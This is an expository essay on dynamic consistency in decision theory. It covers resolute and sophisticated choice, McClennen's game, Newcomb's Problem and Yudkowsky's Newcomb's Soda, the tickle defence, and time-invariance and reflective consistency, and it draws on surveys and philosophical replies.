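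A stock example makes this more appealing. A parent has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than pick a child. The coin favours the daughter. If the past is irrelevant, the parent still prefers a toss to handing over the treat, and should keep tossing for ever. Most parents would say that the first toss settled it. A follower of Hammond can answer that giving the daughter the treat after a fair toss is a different consequence from just giving it to her. It is harder to see how the player at 12:05 could say something similar. She wants the $2,400, it is hers if she asks, and her only reason to gamble is that five minutes ago she might have been out of the game.

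### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent whose later preferences will conflict with her plan can respond in three ways. As in Strotz's model, *naive* choosers ignore the conflict, and *sophisticated* choosers consider only plans they would carry out. *Resolute* choosers adopt the plan that looks best at the start and carry it out, even where they would choose differently if they were facing the remaining options for the first time. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave resolute choice its fullest defence in a 1990 book.

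Hammond's 1976 example is a person thinking of trying an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has started, however, he will prefer to carry on.

McClennen's example uses the gambles above, and the agent's tastes never change. She prefers B to A and C to D. At the start she can accept a slightly improved version of D, which gives her a 34% chance of $2,401 and $1 otherwise. She likes this less than C. Or she can go on, which gives her a 34% chance of reaching a choice between A and B, and nothing otherwise.

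| | Potential addict | Agent with Allais's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Becomes an addict | Goes on, then takes B: a 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | Never takes the drug | Takes the first offer: a 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Takes the drug and stops | Goes on, then takes A: a 33% chance of $2,500 |

The naive agent ends up a dollar worse off than the sophisticated one however the chance event turns out. The sophisticated agent avoids this loss but gets a gamble she likes less than C, which was available all along. Only the resolute agent gets C. She behaves just as Machina recommends, and Lotito treats resolute choice and Machina's proposal as substantially equivalent.

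### McClennen's game

The case for resoluteness is stronger when other people are involved. Yudkowsky discusses a game of McClennen's in which a player called Row moves first, choosing between No-D and D, and a player called Column then chooses between No-U and U. The payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
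| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

U is better for Column whatever Row has done, by 4 to 3 or by 2 to 1. Row expects this, so Row plays D and gets 2 instead of 1. Each player ends up with 2, though both would have done better with No-D and No-U. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who has a reason to defect whatever the other does, Row would prefer No-D if Column were going to play No-U. McClennen concluded that Column's own disposition to maximise causes Column's problem.

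Column could pay for a device that rules out U. If it costs 0.2, Column gets 2.8, which is better than 2. A resolute Column, who could be relied on to play No-U without the device, would get 3.

Column can be a perfect expected-utility maximiser and still have this problem. In advance, Column's best plan is to answer No-D with No-U, but once Row has played No-D, Column does better with U. Row's move is the evidence Column receives before choosing. If Row can foresee Column's plan, the probability of that evidence depends on the plan, and the proof for the umbrella-carrier does not cover such cases. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model is in much the same position. Column's four outcomes also rank in the same order as the agent's in Newcomb's Problem, with Row in the predictor's place.

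Yudkowsky gives a causal theorist's reason for not treating Column like the player with the switch. That player would pay to bind herself because she expects to change her mind, and a private resolution is all she needs. Column expects no change of mind, and at every moment would prefer to play U after No-D. Column pays to influence Row, so Row has to know about the commitment. If Column privately resolves to play No-U and Row does not believe it, Row plays D and Column gets 1, the worst result. Yudkowsky adds that Column would be wiser to resolve to play No-U only if Row plays No-D.

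### Is it rational to be resolute?

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier thought that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns, even if that sometimes means keeping to a plan when a different act would now be better. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you need not actually drink. But if you know that you will see no reason to drink it tomorrow, you can hardly intend to tonight. McClennen and Gauthier accepted that resolute agents will drink the toxin, which is why they can form the intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, those who find it absurd to drink the toxin count this against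 the theory.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, defended the weaker view that there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that people should usually avoid changing a plan in ways they will later regret. On this view, the saver should make her pension payment, since she will be sorry in old age if she keeps putting it off. It is not obvious that anyone should drink the toxin, since a person who keeps the million and skips the illness has little to regret.

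The usual objection to resoluteness is that a resolute agent acts against her present preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry questions what this could mean if a preference is an all-things-considered judgement about what to do. She may care about honouring her commitments, but then her preferences already favour the plan, and she needs no special theory of rationality to follow it. Or she may no longer be free to choose when the time comes, in which case she has precommitted. The entry therefore favours sophisticated choice.

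This objection has more force against McClennen than against Machina. Machina's agent does not override her preference at 12:05, because her preferences are partly about the risk she has already run. In more recent work, Bratman has also moved away from the idea of acting against one's preferences, and suggests that there may instead be rational pressure to change them. Yudkowsky agrees with McClennen that resolute agents do better than sophisticated ones, because they don't have to give anything up to precommit. But he thinks it is better still to decide by a method that gives the same answer at every time, so that the agent needs no resolve. Maximising expected utility is such a method for the Allais gambles, but it is not enough for McClennen's game.

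### Do people follow their plans?

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) studied this type of gamble with real money in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. They split the reasoning that links the two pairs of gambles into four principles and tested each one to see where people depart from it. One principle that failed was timing independence, which requires people to choose the same way whether they commit before a chance event or choose after it. Someone who moves the switch back violates this principle.

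In an experiment published in 2009, John Hey and Lotito compared the three types of chooser. They observed the decisions that subjects made in decision trees and how highly the subjects had valued those trees beforehand. Most subjects behaved naively or resolutely, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. If these subjects are typical, economists who assume that people plan around their future changes of mind are describing a small minority.

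There is some evidence that past risks affect people's choices, as Machina's theory allows. Post and colleagues analysed the television game show *Deal or No Deal* in 2008 and found that contestants' willingness to take risks varied with their luck earlier in the game. However, no contestants in their data faced essentially the same decision after different histories, so the finding does not show that the past itself affected their choices.

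Some apparent reversals may also be mistakes. Gambles C and D are much closer in expected utility than A and B, so a person who chooses with some random error is more likely to choose wrongly between them. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* cites Graham Loomes's argument that such errors may produce some instances of the effect. People may also violate reduction rather than dynamic consistency, by treating a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, which tested all the principles on the same people, found that the size of the probabilities plays an important role in whether people do this.

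### Statistical rules that fail once the data are in

Professional decision rules can also fail the test. A drug regulator may publish a rule for approving drugs and then reject a drug whose trial results satisfy it. Lim and Park show that minimax regret, a popular way of choosing rules, can be expected to produce such conflicts. A rule's regret is the gap between how well it does on average and how well someone who knew the truth would do. Statisticians who use minimax regret choose the rule whose worst-case regret is smallest. They do not need to assign probabilities to the different possibilities.

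Lim and Park take their main example from the econometrician Jörg Stoye. A trial assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment by a fair coin toss. The minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by adding its successes to the other treatment's failures, and recommends the one with the higher score. Suppose the old treatment worked for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The new treatment scores 549 and the old one 551, so the rule recommends the old one. Hardly anyone who saw these data would want to follow the rule, because the new treatment's success rate is 99% against 55%, and the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points.

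The umbrella-carrier's proof fails here because the value of a rule is no longer a sum with fixed weights. The rule's prescription for one set of data affects which possibility is the worst case, and so what it should prescribe for other data. Lim and Park also calculate that, to agree with the rule after seeing the results, someone would have to be certain that the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points, even though the observed difference was 44 points.

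A fair coin would almost never assign 1,000 patients to one treatment and 100 to the other, so the rule loses almost nothing on average by doing badly in this extreme example. But Lim and Park also simulated trials with 1,000 patients and found milder conflicts, in which the rule picks the old treatment and a standard significance test picks the new one. These conflicts have a non-negligible probability, especially when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

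Their remedy is a statistical form of sophisticated choice. The statistician first settles how she will judge her options after each possible set of data, then chooses the rule that is best given those judgements. This requires her to assign probabilities to the possible sets of data, but not to the underlying facts.

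## 2010: Newcomb's Soda and the people who one-box and eat vanilla

By 2010, economists and philosophers had used dynamic consistency to criticise impatient savers, governments and people with Allais's preferences. Yudkowsky applied it to CDT and EDT. He could already use Newcomb's Problem against CDT, because a causal agent would commit to one act and later choose another. To show the same inconsistency in an evidential agent, he needed a case in which she could commit herself before chance had settled the fact she cares about. The chewing-gum case doesn't allow this, because she was born either with the gene or without it, so he replaced the gene with a drink.

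### The set-up

A subject in a double-blind clinical trial is about to drink one of two sodas. A pseudo-random algorithm assigns each soda to half of the subjects. The Chocolate Soda gives people a strong subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda gives them one for vanilla. After her drink, the subject enters a room with a chocolate ice cream and a vanilla one, and eats one of them. She can't detect the desire by introspection, so she can only infer it from which ice cream she picks.

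When the study ends, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, whatever they ate, and everyone who ate vanilla receives $1,000, whatever they drank. The subject knows this. She also knows that 90% of earlier subjects who ate chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and that 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

| | Drank the Chocolate Soda | Drank the Vanilla Soda |
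|---|---|---|
| Eats chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eats vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's Problem, with eating chocolate in place of one-boxing. Eating vanilla is better by $1,000 whichever soda the subject drank. But Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to how it expects the agent to choose, whereas the algorithm assigns the soda without using any information about the subject.

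### What each agent plans and what it chooses

Once an evidential agent is in the room with the ice creams, her sums are the same as for Newcomb's boxes. Chocolate is worth $900,000 to her and vanilla $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Now suppose that before the trial she could commit herself irrevocably to a flavour. The algorithm has not yet run, so her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will get. The chance of the Chocolate Soda is 50% either way:

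- commit to chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- commit to vanilla: (0.5 × $1,001,000) + (0.5 × $1,000) = $501,000

She would commit to vanilla, although she will choose chocolate if she leaves the decision until later.

A causal agent commits to vanilla before the trial, because his calculation is the same as hers. He still prefers vanilla afterwards, because he treats the soda as fixed, which makes vanilla worth $1,000 more to him than chocolate.

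He changes his answer in Newcomb's Problem instead, where an early commitment helps cause the forecast. Yudkowsky assumes that the predictor can forecast a committed agent as easily as an undecided one. With a 90% predictor, committing to one box is therefore worth $900,000 and committing to both is worth $101,000. If he reaches the boxes without having committed, he takes both.

| Problem | Theory | Best commitment beforehand | Choice when the time comes |
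|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Problem | CDT | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Both boxes (better by $1,000) |
| Newcomb's Problem | EDT | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) |
| Newcomb's Soda | CDT | Vanilla ($501,000 against $500,000) | Vanilla (better by $1,000) |
| Newcomb's Soda | EDT | Vanilla ($501,000 against $500,000) | Chocolate ($900,000 against $101,000) |

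Beforehand, both theories recommend one box and vanilla. Each then changes its answer in one of the two problems. A person who takes one box and eats vanilla does in the moment what either theory would have had her commit to. (A causal theorist can deny that there is any inconsistency in Newcomb's Problem, on the grounds that an early decision has effects which a late one lacks.)

The table also bears on Nozick's question of what separates Newcomb's Problem from cases like the smoking lesion, which Gibbard and Harper thought had the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, retell Yudkowsky's answer with two contracts. One, in force before the prediction, binds a causal agent to take one box. The other, in force before a cancer can spread, binds him not to smoke. He would eagerly sign the first but refuse the second, because giving up cigarettes does nothing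 for his health in the smoking lesion. The cases therefore differ in a way that matters even to a causal agent, though he can reply that the difference disappears once the boxes are full or empty.

### The price of being bound

A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor knows that he will take both boxes if nothing stops him, and he values that prospect at $101,000. If something made him take only the opaque box, he could expect $900,000. He would therefore pay up to $799,000 for a device that stopped him from taking the transparent box. Someone who would take only the opaque box anyway can expect the same $900,000 without the device.

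An evidential agent who is sure that she will eat chocolate expects $500,000 from the trial. If she were bound to eat vanilla, she would expect $501,000, so she would pay up to $1,000 to be bound. She would pay this even though she will value chocolate at $900,000 once she is in the room, because before the trial her chance of getting the Chocolate Soda is 50% whatever she expects to eat. She therefore expects $500,000 plus $1,000 times the probability that she eats vanilla. If she thinks the soda will sway her as it swayed the earlier subjects, that probability is 50%, and she would pay only $500.

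The causal agent's price is much higher because his commitment raises his chance of the million from 10% to 90%, while a commitment in the Soda affects only the $1,000.

### Four friends

Yudkowsky thought that many people, especially those without training in decision theory, would find taking one box and eating vanilla most appealing. After writing this down, he tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's Problem. He told them that the predictor had been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, to match the odds in Newcomb's Soda.

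One friend took both boxes and ate vanilla, as a causal agent would. The other three took one box. When Yudkowsky then described Newcomb's Soda to them, two chose vanilla immediately, and one said chocolate, asked to reconsider, and switched to vanilla. Two of the three felt that their answers to the two problems were perfectly consistent. The third felt that his answers clashed in some way but kept them.

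Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sample is small. It also consisted of his friends, he already expected this result when he asked them, and the one-boxers all heard Newcomb's Problem before the Soda. He describes asking what they would choose, not what they would commit to, so he is inferring that their plans and choices agree. Still, none of the four ended up with EDT's answer to the Soda, though three had given its answer to Newcomb's Problem.

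Yudkowsky thinks decision theorists have misread one-boxers ever since Nozick's paper. Bob takes one box, as an evidential agent would, but it does not follow that he is one. If EDT describes how Bob reasons, it must also predict what he does about gum or ice cream, and it seems to fail there.

### What larger surveys asked

Several larger surveys have covered Newcomb's Problem, but they do not pair it with a case like the Soda or the smoking lesion. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the older ones and adds two online studies. After *Scientific American* ran an article with arguments for both sides, 652 readers sent in their answers in 1974. MacCrimmon and Larson questioned 19 people in 1979, and Shafir and Tversky questioned 40 in 1992.

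In the new studies, participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. If a machine has predicted that they will refuse the offer, they already have $1,000,000 in the bank. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake. The second study added that the machine bases its predictions on information it collects before the show. The first study asked participants only what they would receive if the machine were right, while the second also asked what they would receive if it were wrong.

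| Survey | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| First online study | 99 | 85% |
| Second online study | 92 | 34% |

The majority reversed between the two online studies. The paper suggests that the questions about mistakes mattered more than the extra sentence, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the predictions came from and still found mostly one-boxers. Thinking about a mistaken prediction reminds people that the money either is or isn't already in the bank. But the two studies also recruited people through different websites, and each excluded about seven in ten participants, mostly for failing attention checks or misunderstanding the questions. Since answers are this sensitive to presentation, some of Yudkowsky's friends might have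 two-boxed if the question had been worded differently.

Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes, unlike most of the public samples. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 31% one box. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises polls collected by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, in which philosophers, and decision theorists in particular, tended to favour two boxes, while other groups mostly leaned towards one.

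The online studies also asked people to imagine that they had forgotten their decision and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. Causal theorists say that a thoughtful two-boxer should hope to hear that she refused the $1,000, since she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. In the second study, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers gave this answer. Most untrained two-boxers do not seem to separate good news from good choices as CDT's defenders do, just as Yudkowsky's one-boxers did not follow EDT when choosing ice cream.

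### Could people be mixing the two theories?

In 1993 Nozick proposed that people take both kinds of expected utility into account and give each some weight. This can explain why someone would take one box and also chew gum. In Newcomb's Problem, EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If w is the weight on the evidential figure and 1 − w the weight on the causal one, a person takes one box when

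```
w × 799,000 > (1 − w) × 1,000
```

This holds for any w above 0.125%, so even someone who gives EDT very little weight will take one box. In the gum case, with the earlier numbers, 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, and chewing is worse by 61.1 percentage points under EDT. Under CDT, it is better by 6.5 points if half of all people have the gene. A person then gives up gum only if w is above about 9.6%, so anyone with w between 0.125% and about 9.6% takes one box and chews gum.

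Newcomb's Soda rules out this explanation because it has exactly the same stakes as Newcomb's Problem. EDT favours chocolate by $799,000 and CDT favours vanilla by $1,000. An agent who gives EDT a weight above 0.125% therefore takes one box and chocolate, while an agent who gives it less takes two boxes and vanilla. No single weight leads to one box and vanilla, which three of the four friends chose. The weight could change between problems, but one would then have to explain why, which is close to what Nozick had asked in 1969.

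Yudkowsky suggests that his friends were following some third principle, which agrees with EDT about the boxes and with CDT about the ice cream. Later writers have tried to turn it into a formal procedure. Yudkowsky grants that calling the friends coherent is controversial, because people often contradict themselves over the Allais gambles. His evidence is that their choices match the best commitments they could make in advance, so they would have no reason to pay to be bound.

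Neal discusses a similar pattern using an "impersonal" Newcomb's Problem, in which the predictor only estimates what most people in a population would choose, then fills everybody's box or nobody's. He suspects that some people would take one box even here and yet smoke in the smoking lesion. His explanation is less flattering. He attributes the pattern to quasi-magical thinking, Shafir and Tversky's term for acting as if one could influence a fact that is already settled, without believing it.

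In the smoking lesion, people know how the correlation arises and are unsure only whether they have the lesion. They can picture both possibilities and see that smoking is better in each. In Newcomb's Problem, the cause is usually unclear. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and a predictor who might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Taking both boxes is better whichever the predictor uses, but there are too many possibilities to picture them all.

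Both explanations fit the four friends, who knew how the soda worked but not how the predictor worked. Telling people that the predictor uses church lists would not show which explanation is right. A commitment to one box could not affect that forecast, so the best commitment would be to take both, and Yudkowsky's test would give the same answer as Neal's explanation. A better experiment would describe a predictor that studies how each person reasons. If one-boxers then switched to two boxes, Neal's explanation would look stronger. The fall from 85% to 34% in the online studies is some evidence for it, although the machine's method remained vague and a third of the people who understood the set-up still refused the $1,000.

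### The case for chocolate

An evidential theorist can also defend the chocolate ice cream. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, begins by varying the strength of the correlation. Let p be the proportion of chocolate-eaters who had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and also the proportion of vanilla-eaters who had drunk the Vanilla Soda. To an evidential agent, chocolate is worth p × $1,000,000 and vanilla is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal when p is 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's Problem. If the soda has no effect, so that p is 50%, both theories recommend vanilla, which is worth $501,000. Above 50.05%, EDT recommends chocolate while CDT still recommends vanilla.

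The essay then compares winnings over a million rounds with p at 99.9999%. It gives almost $1 trillion for a person who always eats chocolate and about $1 billion for a person who always eats vanilla. But these figures conflict with the random assignment of sodas. Someone who ate chocolate in every round would still get the Vanilla Soda in about half of them, so she would win about $500 billion. Someone who always ate vanilla would win about $501 billion. The correlation comes from people whose flavour varied with their soda, so it doesn't apply to a person with a fixed policy.

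If p is 100%, every vanilla-eater gets only $1,000, which makes eating vanilla look absurd. A comment under the essay answers this objection for a parallel case about genes, and the same answer applies here. The organisers might admit only people whose way of deciding fits their soda. Eating chocolate would then be evidence of having drunk the Chocolate Soda, but not a cause of it. Or the soda might override people's decisions, so that anyone who drank the Vanilla Soda would eat vanilla even after resolving to eat chocolate. Resolving to eat chocolate helps only if the decision influences the soda, and in that case a causal agent also has a reason to do it.

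#### When everyone commits in advance

The essay also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that EDT would commit to vanilla, which assumes that an early commitment is no evidence about the soda. Suppose the earlier subjects had also committed to a flavour before drinking, and the 90% figures describe them. Then 90% of those who committed to vanilla went on to get the Vanilla Soda. An evidential agent who sees herself as a member of this group should commit to chocolate, because its expected payoff is $900,000, compared with $101,000 for vanilla. She will also choose chocolate in the room, so she is dynamically consistent.

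The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to see how such a correlation could arise. The sodas cannot have influenced commitments that people made before drinking them. If the algorithm ignores the commitments, the match in the earlier data was a coincidence, and she has no reason to expect it to continue. If the algorithm takes the commitments into account, she should commit to chocolate, but so should a causal agent, because the commitment now helps to bring about the Chocolate Soda. The case has then become Newcomb's Problem, and EDT is consistent here only because the essay has changed the feature that made the Soda a separate test.

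According to the essay, EDT does favour committing to vanilla if she is the only subject who can commit. On its account, this is consistent with choosing chocolate in the room, because her commitment breaks the evidential link between soda and ice cream, which makes it a different decision problem. Causal theorists give a parallel reply about Newcomb's Problem, but they appeal to a difference in effects rather than in evidence.

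#### People who decide by theory

A commenter raised the same difficulty for the Soda that Sjölander's diagrams raise for the smoking lesion. People who follow EDT or CDT pick the flavour their theory recommends, whichever soda they drank, so the 90% figures must come mainly from people who decide in some other way. The figures therefore don't apply to an agent who settled on a theory before the trial. She should put the chance of the Chocolate Soda at 50% whatever she eats, and EDT then recommends vanilla, both beforehand and in the room.

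The essay's author replied that the soda might affect people's reasoning, so that those who drink the Chocolate Soda find evidential arguments convincing and those who drink the Vanilla Soda find causal ones convincing. Yudkowsky's own explanation of the 90% is similar, since he attributes it to people's remarkable ability to rationalise an answer they already prefer. The commenter answered that the suggestion does not help someone who held their theory before drinking the soda and still holds it afterwards.

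The commenter's point applies only to an evidential agent who is very sure she is immune to the soda's influence. Suppose she assigns probability q to the soda having influenced her as it influenced the others, and otherwise thinks her choice is unrelated to it. If she considers herself equally likely to choose either flavour whether or not the soda influenced her, her chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda is 50% + 40% × q if she eats chocolate and 50% − 40% × q if she eats vanilla. Eating chocolate has the higher expected payoff once q exceeds 0.125%, or 1 in 800. An evidential agent who admits that a strong subconscious desire may have influenced her reasoning will therefore still eat chocolate after planning to eat vanilla.

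Another LessWrong essay, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, defends the evidential answer in medical cases generally. It offers a new example, the Coin Flip Creation problem, which is supposed to share the smoking lesion's structure but make the evidential answer more attractive.

### The tickle defence

Other evidential theorists accept that one should eat vanilla and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends this. Their argument is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s and which also came up in the chewing-gum case. The name comes from a thought experiment in which you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you notice the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box.

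Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells thought that they have something as good, namely knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. A common cause, such as a gene or a soda, can influence a rational person's act only by influencing what she believes and wants. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning as follows. Let C be the presence of the cause, A the act and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Then

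```
Pr(A | T, C) = Pr(A | T, not-C)
```

Given T, the act is equally likely with or without the cause, so Pr(A | T & C) = Pr(A | T & not-C). If the agent is certain of T, she can drop it from both sides, which leaves Pr(A | C) = Pr(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so Pr(C | A) = Pr(C | not-A), and her act gives her no evidence about the cause.

Suppose the subject in Newcomb's Soda could notice which ice cream she craves. If she craves chocolate, she might put her chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda at 90%, whichever ice cream she eats. Eating vanilla is then worth $901,000 to her, and eating chocolate $900,000. If she craves vanilla, she might put the chance at 10%, which makes vanilla worth $101,000 and chocolate $100,000. She eats vanilla in both cases, as she would have committed to do.

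Yudkowsky blocks this defence by making the desire entirely subconscious. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* also rejects the defence, arguing that it changes the case. In the original story the gene causes people to choose gum, but the defenders have it cause an urge that people can notice and override.

Eells could insist that rational agents always know what they want. Schwarz questions this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a book by Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best given her beliefs and desires, which she could do without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would discover a hidden desire while deliberating, as she became confident of what she would do. Schwarz replies that when she is certain she will smoke, she has already made up her mind, and that until then smoking would still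 be bad news.

Schwarz also describes a version of the smoking lesion that avoids the objection about people who decide by theory. The gene causes such a strong desire to smoke that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they all smoke, and it is rational for them to do so. Someone without the gene, who can't tell that she lacks it, would slightly enjoy a cigarette but cares much more about her health. According to EDT, she should refrain, because refraining is a sign that she doesn't have the gene. The correlation holds even if everyone follows EDT, since the gene changes what people want rather than how they reason. The Vanilla Soda could work the same way, but it would have to create a craving strong enough to outweigh the hope of a million dollars.

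#### Does it lead to two boxes?

Eells's reasoning also applies to Newcomb's Problem. Whatever allows the predictor to forecast a choice must also work through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she knows these, she learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. An evidential agent with this self-knowledge therefore eats vanilla and takes two boxes, as a causal agent does. But before the prediction she would still commit to one box, as a causal agent would. The tickle defence therefore makes her consistent in the Soda but inconsistent in Newcomb's Problem, and the most she would pay to be bound rises from $1,000 to $799,000.

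It is less certain that an evidential agent would reason her way to two boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes an objection by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who treats deliberation as a gradual process. At each moment the agent has some probability of taking both boxes, which rises or falls depending on which act currently looks better to her. As she becomes surer of what she will do, she learns less about the box's contents from her choice. EDT favours one-boxing as long as it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points compared with two-boxing.

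Suppose she starts undecided and this gap is 80 points. Taking one box looks far better, so she leans towards it, and the gap shrinks as she grows more certain. When the gap reaches 0.1 points, the two acts are equally good and she stops, nearly certain to take one box. If the gap is 320 × x × (1 − x) points, where x is her probability of taking both boxes, she stops when x is about 0.03%. She ends up taking both boxes only if she was almost sure to do so from the start.

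Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and constructs models in which deliberation does remove the whole correlation, so the evidential agent takes both boxes. The theories then conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

All of this depends on Eells's assumption that the common cause works through beliefs and desires. According to Neal, it can't work that way in Newcomb's Problem, because everyone wants the same money and believes the same things about the set-up. People choose differently only because they follow different decision rules or apply them more or less well. If so, the agent learns nothing about the forecast from knowing what she wants, and EDT still recommends one box. An evidential agent who faced this kind of predictor and could feel the soda's effect on her would take one box and eat vanilla.

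## 2010: Does it matter when a decision is made?

CDT and EDT each recommend one act in advance and another in the moment, but this is not always a fault. A traveller may be willing to pay $200 in January for a ticket to fly in June, but unwilling to pay $900 for it the night before the flight. She is not being inconsistent, because buying early and buying late have different results. Causal theorists make a similar argument about deciding early and late in Newcomb's Problem.

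### The causal theorist's reply

Yudkowsky sets out this reply himself. A causal agent who is going to meet Newcomb's predictor does not expect his preferences to change, unlike Odysseus or the player who pays two pennies over the Allais gambles. He ranks the four possible results by how much money they bring him, from $1,001,000 down to nothing, both before the prediction and when he stands in front of the boxes.

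Suppose the predictor examines him on Tuesday and he chooses on Wednesday. If he commits on Monday to taking one box, he will leave the $1,000 behind, but the predictor will expect this and fill the opaque box. If he waits until Wednesday to decide on one box, he still leaves the $1,000 behind but can no longer influence the predictor. He would pay to commit early for the sake of that influence, much as Column in McClennen's game would pay to influence Row. On this view, deciding on Monday and deciding on Wednesday are different acts with different consequences, and a theory can recommend one without the other.

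### Time-invariance

Yudkowsky answers with a condition that separates Newcomb's Problem from the airline ticket. A problem is *time-invariant* if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when it decided to perform that act. If a problem isn't time-invariant, someone who pays to commit early may just be paying for a better outcome. In a time-invariant problem, people who commit early do no better than people who make the same choice at the last minute, so the only reason to pay is that you expect to choose differently if you wait. Yudkowsky counts this as dynamic inconsistency.

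In Newcomb's Problem, the timing of the decision to one-box doesn't seem to affect the expected payoff. The predictor foresees a last-minute one-boxer as reliably as one who committed in advance, so with a 90% predictor both can expect $900,000. The causal theorist will object that only the agent who committed in advance caused the box to be full.

Yudkowsky points out that an evidential agent has a matching excuse in Newcomb's Soda, where she would commit to vanilla before the trial but then eat chocolate. She can say that the two decisions differ because choosing vanilla is bad news after she has drunk the soda but not news before. If a difference in causal relations excuses CDT, a difference in news should excuse EDT. Yudkowsky would rule out both excuses, because he thinks agents make decisions for the sake of outcomes.

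A committed causal theorist can resist the comparison, since his theory bases decisions on causal relations rather than news. The phrase "the same outcome" is also ambiguous. One could compare the average winnings of people who made the same choice early and late, or ask what difference deciding earlier would have made to a particular agent.

| Comparison | One-boxing in Newcomb's Problem | Eating vanilla in Newcomb's Soda | Which theory is inconsistent |
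|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of early and late deciders | Same: $900,000 for both | Different: $501,000 if early, $101,000 if late | CDT only |
| Difference that deciding earlier would make to one agent | Large, because it could fill the box | None, because it could not change the soda | EDT only |

Yudkowsky can fault both theories only if he reads the phrase in the first way for Newcomb's Problem and in the second way for the Soda. An evidential theorist would use the first reading in both problems and a causal theorist would use the second, so at this stage the definition assumes part of what they disagree about.

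Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He expects causal theorists to suspect that he has assumed his conclusion, and he admits that he has not yet made the case for judging time-invariance by outcomes alone. He declines to press the argument against CDT further at that point.

### Reflective consistency

He instead considers a broader property, *reflective inconsistency*, which an agent has if it wishes it had a different decision procedure. An AI system that can rewrite its own code could act on this wish, while a person may only be able to feel regret. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes its future self would decide differently.

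This makes it harder for the causal theorist to reply that no preference has reversed. Before the prediction, a causal agent who considers switching to a procedure that takes one box will conclude, by CDT's own standards, that switching would help to fill the box. He therefore wants a procedure other than CDT. Yudkowsky allows one exception, a causal agent so proud of his clear thinking that no sum of money could persuade him to give it up. This agent is reflectively consistent, but only because he values the procedure for its own sake.

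It does not follow that the agent's original procedure was irrational. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks a box by the rule "take whichever comes first in the alphabet". It can read her thoughts, so she will not save the child by choosing A *in order to* save the child. A human parent might well be unable to save her daughter. An AI parent could rewrite its code so that, for one hour on a particular day, it picks between labelled boxes alphabetically and does not consider the consequences. The AI ought to do this, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational than maximising expected utility.

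Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) gives a similar example. If a superintelligence will pay you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief may be worth it, "but the Eiffel Tower stays put".

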